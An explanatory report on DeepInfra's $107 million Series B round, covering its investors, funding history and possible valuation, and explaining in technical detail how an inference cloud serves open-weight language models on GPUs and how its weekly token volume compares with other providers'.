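# DeepInfra's $107 Million Series B and the Business of Selling AI Tokens

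## What did DeepInfra raise, and what does it sell?

On 4 May 2026, DeepInfra, a company in Palo Alto, California, announced that it had raised $107 million. The company runs openly released AI models on its own hardware and charges other businesses to use them. In its press release, DeepInfra (2026) named two co-leads for the round: 500 Global, a venture capital firm that managed about $2.2 billion in mid-2025, and Georges Harik, one of Google's earliest engineers. Eight more investors took part: A.Capital Ventures, Crescent Cove, Felicis, Nvidia, Peak6, Samsung Next, Supermicro and Upper90. Nvidia and Supermicro make the kind of hardware that DeepInfra buys.

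One press report, The Recursive's *Why 500 Global and Nvidia Just Bet €91.5m on Deepinfra’s ‘Token Factory’*, also lists BrightCap Ventures, a Bulgarian firm, as an investor in the round. DeepInfra's profile page, *The Final Frontier Is Inference*, includes BrightCap among the company's backers but doesn't list investors by round, so BrightCap may have invested earlier.

The round was a Series B. Startups usually raise a seed round first and then rounds named by letter, and by Series B a company normally has paying customers and wants money to serve more of them. In *DeepInfra Raises $107M Series B to Scale Inference Infrastructure*, Kanapin (2026), one of the founders, listed three uses for the money: more computing capacity around the world, better developer tools, and support for new models as they come out. Kanapin gave no figure for any of them. In May all eight of DeepInfra's data centres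 were in the United States, and The Recursive reported plans for sites in Europe and Asia. The company also said it was processing nearly five trillion tokens a week.

### Tokens, models and chips

A language model processes text in pieces called tokens, many of them shorter than a word. DeepInfra's customer guide *Pricing 101* (2026) estimates that a token averages three to four characters of English, or about three-quarters of a word. The question "How much do 2,000 input and 400 output tokens cost?" is roughly 13 tokens. Models split text slightly differently, so the same page can contain slightly more tokens on one model than on another.

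In training, a developer feeds a model huge amounts of data until it performs well. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Nikola Borisov, DeepInfra's chief executive, compared the two to a human life in a podcast interview, Future Ventures' *Why the Real AI Battle Isn’t Training—It’s Deployment*. People study for ten years or so and then spend forty applying what they know, and he expected models to likewise use most of their computing for inference. Borisov said each token that a large model writes takes hundreds of billions of multiplications, millions of times the work of fetching a web page.

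That load is why most AI models run on GPUs, or graphics processing units, chips that do many multiplications at once. Nvidia sells them in generations. Hopper includes the H100 and H200, Blackwell followed with the B200 and B300, and Vera Rubin comes next. Newer chips are faster and have more memory, so a large model fits on fewer of them. The B300s that DeepInfra rents out have 270 gigabytes of memory each, and the H100s have 80. In late November 2026, DeepInfra charged $5.89 an hour for a B300 and $2.90 for an H100.

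A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private. The developers of DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Llama have published theirs, so these are called open-weight models. (DeepInfra calls them "open-source", although developers of such models often keep the training data private.) Anyone can download an open-weight model, but they need enough GPUs to run it and the skill to use those GPUs efficiently. Most companies have neither, and DeepInfra's business is to supply both.

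DeepInfra is what the industry calls an inference cloud. It loads published models onto its own GPUs and sells access to them, usually at a price per million tokens. Borisov distinguished this from renting out servers, which many other cloud companies do, because the customer gets a working model and never has to deal with the machine it runs on.

DeepInfra based much of its pitch for the round on agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task through many model calls and tool uses, with little human input. The company said a single task takes 50 to 100 calls or more, so a host can bill for a hundred requests from one user instruction.

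### How a customer switches and pays

Suppose an online shop has built a customer assistant on one of OpenAI's models. Its code sends requests through OpenAI's API (application programming interface), a fixed format that programs use to make requests of each other. DeepInfra accepts the same format. According to its documentation, the shop's programmer would need to change only three settings to switch: the web address for requests, the secret key that identifies the paying account, and the name of the model. DeepInfra warns, though, that it may not support every OpenAI option. Much other serving software also accepts this format, according to a Modular handbook, so the shop could later leave DeepInfra by changing the same three settings.

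A shopper now types a question. The code sends that question to DeepInfra together with the shop's standing instructions and the whole conversation so far, because the model keeps nothing from one request to the next. All of this counts as input. The reply counts as output and costs more per token. If the opening stretch of the prompt is identical to one that DeepInfra has handled recently, as standing instructions tend to be, DeepInfra can reuse the stored work and bill that stretch as cached input, at a discount on many models. The charge for one exchange is then:

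cost = (fresh input tokens × input price + cached input tokens × cached price + output tokens × output price) ÷ 1,000,000

where each price is for a million tokens.

In late November 2026, DeepInfra listed DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a Chinese open-weight model, at $0.14 per million tokens of fresh input, $0.0042 for cached input and $0.42 for output, after a 30% discount. At those prices, an exchange with 2,000 tokens of input and 400 of output costs $0.000448, less than a twentieth of a cent. If half of the input is cached, the cost falls to about $0.000312. A shop with 50,000 customers who each have eight such exchanges a month would pay around $179 a month, or $125 with caching. In its pricing guide, DeepInfra gets $720 for the same case, using higher rates meant only as an illustration. Either way, a shop this size brings in little revenue, so the business depends on volume.

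The shop can prepay and draw down a balance, or receive an invoice at the start of the following month. There are no long-term contracts at this level. On some models it can also pay 50% more for priority over other customers at busy times, or 20% less if it can tolerate delays, which may run to ten minutes when the model is busy.

Besides text by the token, DeepInfra sells generated images by the picture and transcription by the minute of audio. It also rents GPUs to customers who want to run their own models. *DeepInfra*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, describes a top-end product called DeepCluster, in which DeepInfra buys and operates between 256 and 5,000 B300 GPUs that the customer owns, on terms of three to five years. The price list also includes Claude and Gemini. The public cannot download either of those, so DeepInfra is presumably passing requests on to another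 company's service.

DeepInfra's own texts give different counts of the models it offers. Kanapin's blog post on the round gave "150+" open-source models, the press release of the same day "190+", and the company's quick-start guide "100+". These figures don't strictly conflict, since each is only a lower bound, and the catalogue changes as the company adds and retires models. Still, the round numbers in its marketing are best treated as approximate.

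### From imo to the Series B

Nikola Borisov, Georgios Papoutsis and Yessenzhar Kanapin founded DeepInfra in September 2022. They had met while building the backend of imo, a messaging app with more than 200 million monthly users, according to Felicis, a venture firm that has backed the company from the start. DeepInfra's press release called them the "team behind" imo, and SiliconANGLE's *Deepinfra lands $107M in funding to build out its dedicated inference cloud* (2026) reported that the same engineers created the app. That is a slight overstatement, because Borisov joined imo in June 2010, straight from university, when it was already running as a website that gathered several chat networks into one window. He rose to director of engineering, left in March 2020, and then spent two years at another startup, HalloApp, before DeepInfra, according to The Org's *Nikola Borisov*.

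Their experience at imo explains why DeepInfra chose to own its machines from the outset. Around 2012 imo became a phone app for voice and video calls that worked on slow 2G and 3G networks, and in about three years a team of some 20 people grew its network from nothing to over 200 million users. Calls use a lot of bandwidth, and Borisov told Future Ventures that imo could not have afforded them at Amazon's cloud prices, so it bought its own servers and Borisov ended up negotiating with data centres and internet providers. Borisov reckoned that Snapchat, with perhaps twice as many users, was spending over ten times as much on cloud bills, though this is a founder's recollection without accounts to support it. Growth at imo flattened once WhatsApp, which had the larger network, added calls.

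DeepInfra started two months before the release of ChatGPT and turned to language models afterward. It came into public view in November 2023, when it announced an $8 million seed round led by A.Capital and Felicis. Felicis dates its own seed investment to 2022, so at least some of the money arrived well before the announcement. VentureBeat, which broke the story, emphasized that DeepInfra charged $1 per million input or output tokens, compared with $10 for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and $11.02 for Anthropic's Claude 2. The comparison was flattering because DeepInfra's price was for Llama 2 or a similar model, which was weaker than GPT-4 Turbo. But DeepInfra was targeting small and medium-sized businesses, and a tenth of the price was still a serious offer to a small business that needed only a passable chatbot.

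DeepInfra raised an $18 million Series A, led by Felicis and Harik, in April 2025. Kanapin (2025) announced the round in *A Milestone on Our Journey Building DeepInfra* and mentioned that a large shipment of Blackwell GPUs had just arrived, with more on order. Fenwick, the company's law firm, said the money was for more computing resources, including Nvidia hardware. DeepInfra was already spending investors' money on chips a year before its $107 million Series B.

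Add $8 million, $18 million and $107 million and the disclosed total is $133 million. Several databases of startup funding give less, and in each case the shortfall comes from a missing round:

| Source | Total shown | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Fundable | $133 million | Nothing |
| Sacra, summary box | $125 million | Apparently the seed, which its own text includes |
| Toolradar | $107.1 million | The $8 million seed and the Series A |
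| Raising.fi | $26 million | The Series B |

Toolradar's extra $0.1 million is a $125,000 "seed" round that it dates to June 2026, a month after the Series B. Neither Sacra nor Fundable lists this round, and it may be an error.

### Georges Harik's part in the round

According to the World Economic Forum's short biography, *Georges Harik*, he was one of Google's first ten employees, holds a doctorate in computer science, and is a founder of imo. DeepInfra's profile page also lists Georges and Ralph Harik as co-founders of imo, and as advisers or angel investors (individuals who put their own money into young companies). Borisov remembered Georges Harik as about the seventh employee at Google, where he ran Gmail and started the AdSense advertising business. SiliconANGLE describes him as one of Google's first cloud engineers, which looks like a mistake.

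Georges Harik, who co-led the Series B, had founded the company where DeepInfra's founders learned their trade. Borisov recalled that both Hariks gave advice when the team was deciding what to build, and that Georges, who was heavily involved in AI research, urged them towards a product that would serve it. In 2025 Kanapin called him "our earliest believer and advisor".

An existing backer co-led the round, which makes the share price weaker evidence of DeepInfra's value than if only new investors had led. The lead investor normally negotiates the price and other terms, and the smaller investors accept them. When a new investor leads, the price is some evidence of what the company is worth to someone with no earlier stake to protect. An existing backer knows the business far better, and putting in more money shows confidence, but a high price also raises the paper value of the shares it already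 holds. Insiders also sometimes lead because outsiders have declined. In DeepInfra's round, Harik, Felicis and A.Capital had all invested before, while 500 Global appears in none of the announcements of earlier rounds. Having a new investor removes most of the concern, but how much remains depends on how much of the $107 million each lead contributed, which DeepInfra did not disclose.

### The valuation, the revenue and the debt

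DeepInfra's press release also gave no valuation, meaning the value of the whole company implied by the price investors paid per share. No later announcement seems to have given one by early December 2026. The "Valuation & Funding" section of Sacra's profile covers only the funding.

Private companies often don't disclose their valuations, but some companies similar to DeepInfra have. Dina (2026), in *Runpod hits $1bn valuation on $100M raise*, reported that Runpod, another AI computing company, raised a round of almost the same size in June. Modal, an AI cloud firm, disclosed its revenue as well as its valuation in October. Stanciuc (2026), in *Modal raises $750M at $15.75bn valuation as run rate tops $1bn*, noted that investors had valued Modal at $4.65 billion only five months earlier. DeepInfra was worth about $1.07 billion in May if its investors bought a tenth of the company, roughly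 the share Runpod's investors bought, or $535 million if they bought a fifth. No public information shows which estimate is closer, and either could quickly go out of date, as Modal's earlier valuation did.

DeepInfra said its revenue had tripled since the beginning of 2026 but gave no dollar amount. It is even less clear whether the round included debt. The company called the $107 million "Series B funding", which suggests a sale of shares, but Fenwick titled its notice "Financing", which can also mean loans. Fenwick had used "Series A Funding" the year before, though the change may only reflect a lawyer's usual wording. If part of the money was borrowed, DeepInfra would owe fixed repayments on GPUs that lose value every year, and the valuations worked out above would be too high.

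## How does an inference cloud turn graphics chips into tokens?

In 2023 Borisov told VentureBeat that the challenge in serving a language model is to "fit people together onto the same servers". Generating a reply for one user typically uses less than a hundredth of the GPU's arithmetic capacity. A host that served customers one at a time would have to charge each for the whole chip, so inference clouds devote much of their engineering to letting customers share it.

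### The path of a request

The shop assistant in the earlier example sends 2,000 tokens of input and gets 400 back. Its request reaches the host's API as text. The server checks the secret key, arranges the instructions and conversation in the format the model's developer used in training, and converts the result into a list of numbers, one per token. A load balancer then picks a group of GPUs that already has the model in memory, because loading a model for each request would take far too long. Cloudflare, which also hosts open-weight models, wrote its own serving software partly to load models faster, but the largest still take up to 20 seconds to start, according to Chen, Flansburg and Krasnov in *Building the foundation for running extra-large language models*.

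On the chosen machines, a scheduler holds the request until enough memory is free. The model then answers in two stages. In prefill, it processes all 2,000 input tokens together and produces the first token of the reply. It also stores intermediate results for every input token, called keys and values, in the KV cache. In decode, the model generates the other 399 tokens one at a time, because each depends on the one before. The KV cache holds the earlier results so the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation at every step.

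The server turns each new token back into text and sends it to the shop straight away, which is why chatbot replies appear a few words at a time. When the model produces an end-of-reply marker or reaches a length limit, the server counts the tokens for the bill and either deletes the KV cache or saves it for the next request.

Decode usually takes most of the time. The shop's reply takes ten seconds at 25 milliseconds per token and forty seconds at 100 milliseconds. Both speeds are realistic. Chen and colleagues cut the time per token on Cloudflare's slower requests from about 100 milliseconds to between 20 and 30.

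### Why the two stages need different things

To process a token, the GPU multiplies the numbers that represent it by the model's weights. It first has to move the weights from its main memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic. During prefill, the GPU can load a weight once and use it for every token in the prompt, but during decode it can use that weight for only one token for each user before it has to load it again.

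The difference is large because GPUs calculate much faster than they fetch data from memory. At 16-bit precision, a recent data-centre GPU can do around 300 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. Decode for a single user needs only one or two operations per byte, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of AI chips. Prefill is therefore limited by arithmetic speed, and decode by memory bandwidth, the rate at which data leaves the memory. Newer chips have widened the gap. From Nvidia's A100 to its B200, two generations later, arithmetic speed rose about sevenfold and bandwidth about fourfold.

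### The speed limit for one user

The highest possible decode speed follows from one division:

tokens per second for one user ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the model in the earlier price example, is a mixture-of-experts model, so most of its parameters are in separate blocks called experts. In every layer, a small gating network picks 6 of 384 experts to process each token. According to the developer's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the main model has 552 billion parameters, of which 16 billion are active for each output token.

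The bytes follow from the number format. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a deployment guide from an open-source project that makes serving software, shows that the experts take half a byte per parameter and nearly everything else takes one byte. The experts have about 543 billion parameters between them, so 6 out of every 384 come to 8.5 billion parameters, or 4.2 gigabytes. Another 7.4 billion parameters, which every token uses, add 7.4 gigabytes. The GPU therefore reads 11.6 gigabytes for each token. A B200 can read 8,000 gigabytes a second, which gives:

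8,000 ÷ 11.6 ≈ 690 tokens per second

The true ceiling is a little lower because this calculation leaves out the output layer and some smaller items. The full model takes 511 gigabytes, more than any single Blackwell GPU can store. A host normally spreads it over several GPUs, and the ceiling rises with their combined bandwidth.

Real speeds are much lower. For a single user on a workstation with one GB300, a newer Blackwell chip, vLLM's guide lists 90.5 tokens per second. Part of the shortfall arises because that machine had to keep almost a quarter of the experts in the main processor's slower memory. Fixed delays also slow generation for a single user. *Chasing the Batch-1 Floor* (2026), from LMSYS, the group behind another serving program called SGLang, examined these delays on Ling-3.0-flash, another mixture-of-experts model. Each step ran several hundred small GPU programs lasting a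 few microseconds each, and starting one took about as long as its arithmetic. Before LMSYS tuned the software, the GPUs were busy for only about two-thirds of each step.

The formula also applies to very slow hardware. *Cacheable by Design* (2026) describes a test of Qwen3-235B, which needs about 12 gigabytes of expert weights per token, on a machine that read them from a solid-state drive at 2.4 gigabytes per second. The formula predicted 0.20 tokens per second from a cold start, and the measured speed was 0.128. Reading the weights for one token took this drive five seconds and would take a B200 about 1.5 milliseconds.

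### Batching, and why experts limit it

A host gets around the limit by batching, or running tokens from many users through the model in the same step. The GPU reads each weight once and uses it for everyone in the batch. With a dense model, which uses all of its parameters for every token, a batch of 16 cuts the weight data read per token to a sixteenth.

Mixture-of-experts models gain less at first, because different users need different experts. The table below gives estimates for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, assuming that each token picks its experts at random:

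| Users in the batch | Experts needed in each layer (of 384) | Gigabytes read per step | Gigabytes read per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| 16 | 86 | 68 | 4.2 |
| 64 | 244 | 180 | 2.8 |
| 256 | 377 | 274 | 1.1 |
| 1,024 | 384 | 279 | 0.27 |

With 16 users, the data read per token falls by less than two-thirds, because hardly any of them share an expert. It falls much further once the batch needs nearly every expert, since more users then add little to the total read. Going from 256 users to 1,024 adds only 2% to that total and produces four times as many tokens. A host therefore needs hundreds of simultaneous users on the same model to get the full benefit of this design, and a rarely used model stays expensive to run.

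To make small batches share more experts, Oncescu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunistic Expert Activation*, changed the gating so that tokens could use experts the GPU had already loaded for other tokens in the batch. With 16 users, this cut the time spent in the expert layers by 39% on Qwen3-30B and 15% on Qwen3-235B, with no statistically significant loss of accuracy. However, a user's answer can then depend on other users' requests in the batch.

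Even a large batch may leave some of a chip's computing capacity unused. *LatentMoE* (2026) estimates that memory bandwidth remains the limit for Qwen3-235B on Nvidia's GB200 until each expert receives about 1,400 tokens per step. Services tuned for quick replies typically supply only a few hundred per expert. Each expert in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash receives on average one token in 64, so a similar threshold would require about 90,000 tokens per step.

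Prefill has a milder version of the same problem. When the shop's 2,000-token prompt is spread over 384 experts, each gets only about 31 tokens. Serving programs therefore combine prompts from several users. The settings in vLLM's guide let a B300 that handles only prefill process up to 16,384 tokens at once.

### Keeping the batch full

A fixed batch wastes capacity because replies vary in length. If the shop's 400-token reply shares a fixed batch with a 4,000-token reply, its place stays empty for 3,600 steps. Continuous batching solves this by letting the scheduler replace a finished request after any step. The technique is now a standard part of serving software, as vLLM's guide to its internals shows.

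New requests arrive while the system is still generating replies for other users. Each new request needs prefill, and a long prompt can delay everyone else's next token. Schedulers reduce this delay by splitting long prompts into chunks and processing one chunk at a time between decode steps, but the new request then waits longer for its first token.

Memory also limits the batch size, because each user needs a separate KV cache and the model's weights take up most of the space. The weights of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with over a trillion parameters, take about 560 gigabytes. Eight H100s together have 640 gigabytes, and Chen and colleagues were able to leave a little over 30 gigabytes for all users' caches.

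Model developers have greatly reduced the size of the KV cache. DeepSeek's first model needed about 389,000 bytes of cache for each token of conversation, going by the figures in the technical report, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash needs 890. A 100,000-token conversation would take 39 gigabytes on the old model, about half the memory of an H100, and 89 megabytes on the new one. Much of the reduction comes from letting several layers share one cache and storing it in four-bit numbers.

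The new model also reads little of its cache at each step. A layer reads the last 128 tokens and no more than 512 selected entries from further back. In older designs, the amount read grows with the length of the conversation, which slows decoding.

Even so, memory can run out. The workstation in vLLM's guide had room for 3.09 million tokens of cache, or about 30 conversations of 100,000 tokens each. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day‑0 Support for DeepSeek‑V4.1* (2026) describes one way to free space. The model has 189 gibibytes of lookup tables but reads only a few rows of them per token. LMSYS moved the tables from four GB300 GPUs into the main processors' memory, which left room for 36% more KV cache at about the same speed.

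### Reusing work from earlier prompts

A host can also keep the KV cache after a reply and reuse it. The results for each token depend only on that token and the text before it, so two prompts that start the same way have identical caches up to the point where they differ. If one word near the start changes, the host can't reuse the cache from that word on, so the shop gets its discount only on the opening text its prompts share.

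Agents benefit most from this because every call resends the whole conversation (vLLM, 2026). Suppose an agent makes 50 calls and each adds 2,000 tokens. Over the whole task, the host would process 2.55 million input tokens without reuse, but only 100,000 with perfect reuse.

Reusing caches requires storing them and finding them again. Agents often pause while a tool runs, and a cache left in GPU memory during the pause takes space from other users. Hosts therefore move caches to the main processor's memory or to solid-state drives and load them back when the next call arrives. According to 卜's article *DeepSeek全面开源推理框架* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, DeepSeek has about 100 pebibytes of storage for these caches (a pebibyte is roughly a million gigabytes) and keeps them for up to three days for agents and seven for chatbots.

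The load balancer also has to send a returning conversation to machines that can reach its cache, even when others are less busy. Cloudflare asked customers to label requests from the same session so that it could do this. Among its heaviest internal users, the share of input that came from the cache at peak times rose from 60% to 80%, so the share that still needed prefill fell by half, from 40% to 20%.

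To save storage, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash keeps the long-range part of its cache and discards the detailed part, which covers the most recent 128 tokens. When the conversation resumes, the model recomputes the detailed part for those tokens without the detailed entries for earlier ones, so the result is approximate. A related shortcut runs the later layers on only the last 128 tokens of a prompt. LMSYS found that this raised prefill speed on four GB300s by 37%, and that the model answered competition mathematics problems correctly in 453 of 480 attempts both with and without it.

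### Storing weights in fewer bits

Decode speed depends on the number of bytes read, so smaller weights make a model faster. Developers have traditionally released models with 16 bits per weight. NVFP4, the format Nvidia built into its Blackwell chips, uses four.

Ignoring the sign, a four-bit NVFP4 value can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6. To cover a useful range, NVFP4 divides the weights into groups of 16 and stores an eight-bit scale for each group. The GPU multiplies each value by its group's scale. If the largest weight in a group is 0.12, dividing it by a scale of 0.02 gives exactly 6. A weight of 0.055 in the same group becomes 2.75, which rounds to 3, and the GPU later reads it back as 0.06. With the scales included, NVFP4 takes about 4.5 bits per weight.

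According to the survey of AI chips, a dense model with 70 billion parameters can generate at most 57 tokens per second for one user on a B200 at 16 bits, and 229 at four bits. That fourfold increase is about as large as the rise in bandwidth from the A100 to the B200. A model stored in fewer bits also needs fewer GPUs or leaves more room for KV cache.

The rounding error can make the model less accurate, by an amount that depends on the model and on how carefully the host converts it. According to Sultanbekova (2026), in *How DeepInfra Built on NVIDIA's Inference Stack and Why It Paid Off*, DeepInfra converts models to NVFP4 with ModelOpt, an Nvidia tool, and says the converted models lose no meaningful accuracy.

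A host can make this saving only once, and for some models the developer has already made it. DeepSeek publishes the experts of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in MXFP4, a similar four-bit format with groups of 32. DeepInfra can gain much less from converting such a model than from converting an older 16-bit one.

### Separate machines for prefill and decode

A host can avoid the delays from new prompts altogether by running prefill and decode on different GPUs, which the industry calls disaggregated serving. One set of machines processes the prompt and builds the KV cache, then sends the cache over a fast network to another set, which generates the reply. The host can tune each set for its own work and resize it separately.

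This change cut Cloudflare's time per token from 100 milliseconds to between 20 and 30 on the same number of GPUs, even though traffic was growing.

The best split of GPUs between prefill and decode depends on the traffic. In tests of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on B300s, vLLM's guide uses 4 GPUs for prefill and 8 for decode with 256 simultaneous agent sessions. With 3,584 sessions, it uses 10 for prefill and still 8 for decode. If a host chooses the wrong split, one group of GPUs sits idle while requests queue for the other.

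Moving the cache also takes time and network capacity, although the smaller caches of newer models have made this much cheaper.

Scale is the bigger obstacle for a company like DeepInfra. Riley (2026) reported in *DeepSeek open-sources DeepInfer, the inference framework behind its production services* that the smallest arrangement DeepSeek calls efficient has 64 GPUs for prefill and 64 for decode. DeepSeek can keep that many GPUs busy with a single model, but DeepInfra offers more than a hundred models, and probably only the most popular could do the same.

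### Spreading a model over many GPUs

A model that is too big for one GPU can be divided in several ways. Tensor parallelism splits each layer across the GPUs, so they all work on the same token together. This speeds up a single reply, but the GPUs have to combine their results in every layer. Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a different set of consecutive layers, which needs less communication but doesn't make a single token any faster. Expert parallelism gives each GPU some of the experts and sends every token to the GPUs that have the ones it needs. DeepInfra says in *Building Efficient AI Inference on NVIDIA Blackwell Platform* (2026) that it chooses among the three according to the model and the request.

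Expert parallelism suits large batches. If a batch is large enough to need every expert in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and each GPU has its own copy of the 7.4 gigabytes that all tokens use, then each of 8 GPUs reads about 41 gigabytes per step. That takes a B200 at least 5 milliseconds. With 32 GPUs, each reads about 16 gigabytes, which takes at least 2 milliseconds. Each GPU also stores fewer experts, which leaves more memory for KV caches.

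But tokens then have to travel between GPUs in every expert layer, and slow links would cancel out the gain. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 rack joins 72 GPUs with fast links for this kind of work. Nvidia's *Example Workload* spreads the experts of DeepSeek-R1, an older model, over 64 GPUs for decode and only 4 for prefill.

Some experts also get more tokens than others, and a step can't finish until the busiest GPU does. The usual remedy is to make extra copies of the busiest experts, which uses some of the memory saved by spreading experts across GPUs. The largest setups in vLLM's guide keep 32 extra copies.

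### Drafting several tokens at once

Speculative decoding gets more than one token out of each reading of the weights. A small, fast draft model proposes the next few tokens. The main model then checks all of them in a single step, much as it processes a prompt in prefill. It accepts the proposals up to the first one it rejects and supplies the next token itself. Because the main model checks or generates every token, a correct implementation doesn't lower the quality of the text. Multi-token prediction works the same way, except that the drafts come from extra layers that the developer trained as part of the main model. DeepInfra uses both, including a drafting method called Eagle.

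Speed then depends on two quantities:

time per token ≈ time per step ÷ tokens accepted per step

LMSYS tested this on Ling-3.0-flash with four Blackwell GPUs and one user. With multi-token prediction, a step took about 5 milliseconds and yielded 3.25 tokens, or 1.53 milliseconds per token. With DSpark, a newer drafting method from DeepSeek, a step took nearly 8 milliseconds but yielded almost 10 tokens, or 0.78 milliseconds per token. But the test used random text, and the number of accepted tokens depends heavily on the text being generated.

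The gains on other models are smaller but still substantial. On Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, LMSYS (2026) raised the speed for one user from about 113 tokens per second to 423. Nvidia compared two drafting methods on two smaller models and found average speed-ups between 1.7 and 2.8 times. The technique works well for agents because their requests to tools follow a fixed layout and are easy to predict.

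With a single user, most of the GPU's arithmetic capacity is idle, so checking a few extra tokens adds little calculation time. But a mixture-of-experts model may have to read more weights to check them. If DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash checks five proposals along with one token of its own, and all six are routed to experts at random, it reads 32 gigabytes instead of 11.6. It would have to accept more than 2.7 tokens per step to reduce the reading per token. The benchmarks in vLLM's guide assume 3.51, which would make the net gain about 28%. The real gain is probably larger, because neighbouring tokens may well share experts and drafting spreads the fixed delays over more tokens.

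A large batch leaves less computing capacity idle, so every rejected proposal uses capacity that could have gone to another user's token. *DSpark* presents DeepSeek's method of the same name for reducing this waste. The method estimates how likely the main model is to accept each proposal and skips the unlikely ones when the system is busy. In DeepSeek's own service, this cut the number of proposals to check by about 30% and raised total output by an estimated 4% to 7%, compared with checking all five every time.

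### The software

Few hosts write all of this themselves, because most of it is available as free software. An inference engine runs a model on a group of GPUs and includes the scheduler, the KV cache and the low-level code for the chip. The main open engines are vLLM, SGLang and Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM. Dynamo, which Nvidia announced in March 2025, works with any of the three and manages them across machines. It directs requests to machines that have the right cache, coordinates separate prefill and decode groups, moves caches between kinds of memory, and adds or removes machines as traffic changes.

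On 20 October 2026, DeepSeek released another engine, DeepInfer, which runs its own service. The name's likeness to DeepInfra's seems to be accidental. DeepInfer began as a modified copy of vLLM. According to Riley, it supports only DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash for now, and runs on Nvidia's Blackwell chips and Huawei's Ascend 950 but not on Hopper. DeepSeek did not release its code for managing caches and balancing load, saying that both depended too closely on its internal systems. A rival can therefore copy the engine, but has to build or borrow much of what makes cache reuse work across a large cluster.

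| Program | Maker | What it does | Does DeepInfra say it uses it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorRT-LLM | Nvidia | Engine | Yes |
| Dynamo | Nvidia | Coordinates engines on many machines | Yes |
| vLLM | Open-source project | Engine | Not stated |
| SGLang | Open-source project led by LMSYS | Engine | Not stated |
| DeepInfer | DeepSeek | Engine for one model | Not stated |

DeepInfra's answers come from Sultanbekova's June 2026 post, four months before DeepInfer appeared, so the company may have tried DeepInfer since. Sultanbekova also says that DeepInfra uses Dynamo to separate prefill from decode and to send requests to the right cache. Nvidia, in its own post, also names DeepInfra as a user of its inference software.

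The techniques therefore give DeepInfra little advantage over competitors, who can download the same programs. DeepInfra can still gain by setting up the programs better or sooner. Sultanbekova says DeepInfra was serving DeepSeek V4 to customers on the day the model was released, and that direct contact with Nvidia's engineers helped.

### Speed for each user or output per GPU

Whatever software it uses, a host still has to decide how many users share each GPU. Bigger batches produce more tokens in total, but each user gets them more slowly. The workstation tests of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in vLLM's guide show both effects:

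| Simultaneous users | Total tokens per second | Tokens per second for each user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.5 | 90.5 |
| 2 | 124 | 62 |
| 4 | 168 | 42 |
| 8 | 302 | 38 |
| 12 | 378 | 32 |
| 16 | 416–423 | 26 |

With 16 users, the machine produced 4.6 times as much as with one, but each user got less than a third of the speed a single user got. The increase in total output was larger than the estimate of about 2.7 times based on weight reading, presumably because the users also shared the fixed delays.

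An agent task of 50 consecutive calls, each producing 400 tokens, takes about 3.7 minutes on the workstation with one user and 13 minutes with sixteen, counting only decode time. But the workstation completes 75 such tasks an hour with sixteen users, compared with 16 for a single user, so the hardware cost of each task falls by almost four-fifths.

Hosts often promise a minimum speed and then serve as many users as they can at that speed. vLLM's *From Day 0 to Production SLAs* (2026) describes this for GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on 24 B300 chips. The limit was about 20 milliseconds per token, but the first set-up took nearly 40 on prompts of 16,000 tokens. The engineers cut this to 17, partly by dividing the model in a way that did not maximize total output.

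Better hardware and software improve both reply speed and total output, but providers still have to trade one against the other. Gimlet Labs, a rival inference cloud, uses different kinds of chip for different parts of the work. Asgar, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report in *Announcing Gimlet's Series B* that this makes replies 5 to 10 times faster for the same electrical power, or raises total output by a similar factor at the same speed. That is a vendor's claim, but even Gimlet presents the two gains as alternatives.

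DeepInfra leaves part of the choice to its customers by charging extra for priority and discounting requests that can wait. It can use the discounted requests to fill batches that would otherwise run half empty.

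## How large is five trillion tokens a week?

An inference cloud needs heavy traffic to fill its batches, so DeepInfra's volume affects its costs as well as its publicity. When it announced the Series B in May 2026, DeepInfra said it was processing nearly five trillion tokens a week, or at most:

5,000,000,000,000 tokens ÷ 604,800 seconds ≈ 8.3 million tokens per second

Five trillion tokens a week is 0.71 trillion a day, or roughly 22 trillion a month. At three-quarters of a word per token, it is about six million words a second.

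In May 2024, all of Google's products together processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month, as Pichai (2026), Google's chief executive, recalled in *I/O 2026*. By its Series B two years later, DeepInfra was processing more than twice that amount, at five trillion tokens a week, but Google's total had risen about 330-fold.

### One weekly scale

Companies quote tokens per minute, day, week or month, and these rates are easy to confuse. In *One trillion tokens per day. Is that a lot?*, Tunguz (2025) put Microsoft's Foundry service at about 1.7 trillion tokens a month, but the Microsoft statement quoted there gave 50 trillion for the latest month. The 1.7 trillion must be a daily figure, since 50 trillion a month is about 1.7 trillion a day.

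The table below converts several such figures to tokens per week. Google's figures come from Pichai, Together AI's from Tunguz, and the one for OpenAI from Aubakirova and Midha (2025). The July figure for Fireworks, another host of open-weight models, comes from the company's own post, *Announcing our Series D and $1B ARR*. The earlier Fireworks figure comes from *Fireworks AI CEO explains why AI's infrastructure can't keep up*, a summary on an automated news site, and is less reliable.

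The last two rows are for OpenRouter, a router that takes requests from developers and sends each one to one of several competing hosts of the same model. The May total is the sum of the daily counts for all 67 hosts listed in OpenRouter's *Providers* (2026) around 1 May. The November total comes from Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026), which tracks the router's traffic. Vantage counted 2.70 trillion tokens for DeepInfra on 27 November, or 7.8% of the router's traffic, which gives a total of about 35 trillion.

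| Whose tokens | Date | Reported figure | Conversion | Trillions per week | Multiple of DeepInfra's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInfra | May 2026 | Nearly 5 trillion a week | None | 5 | 1 |
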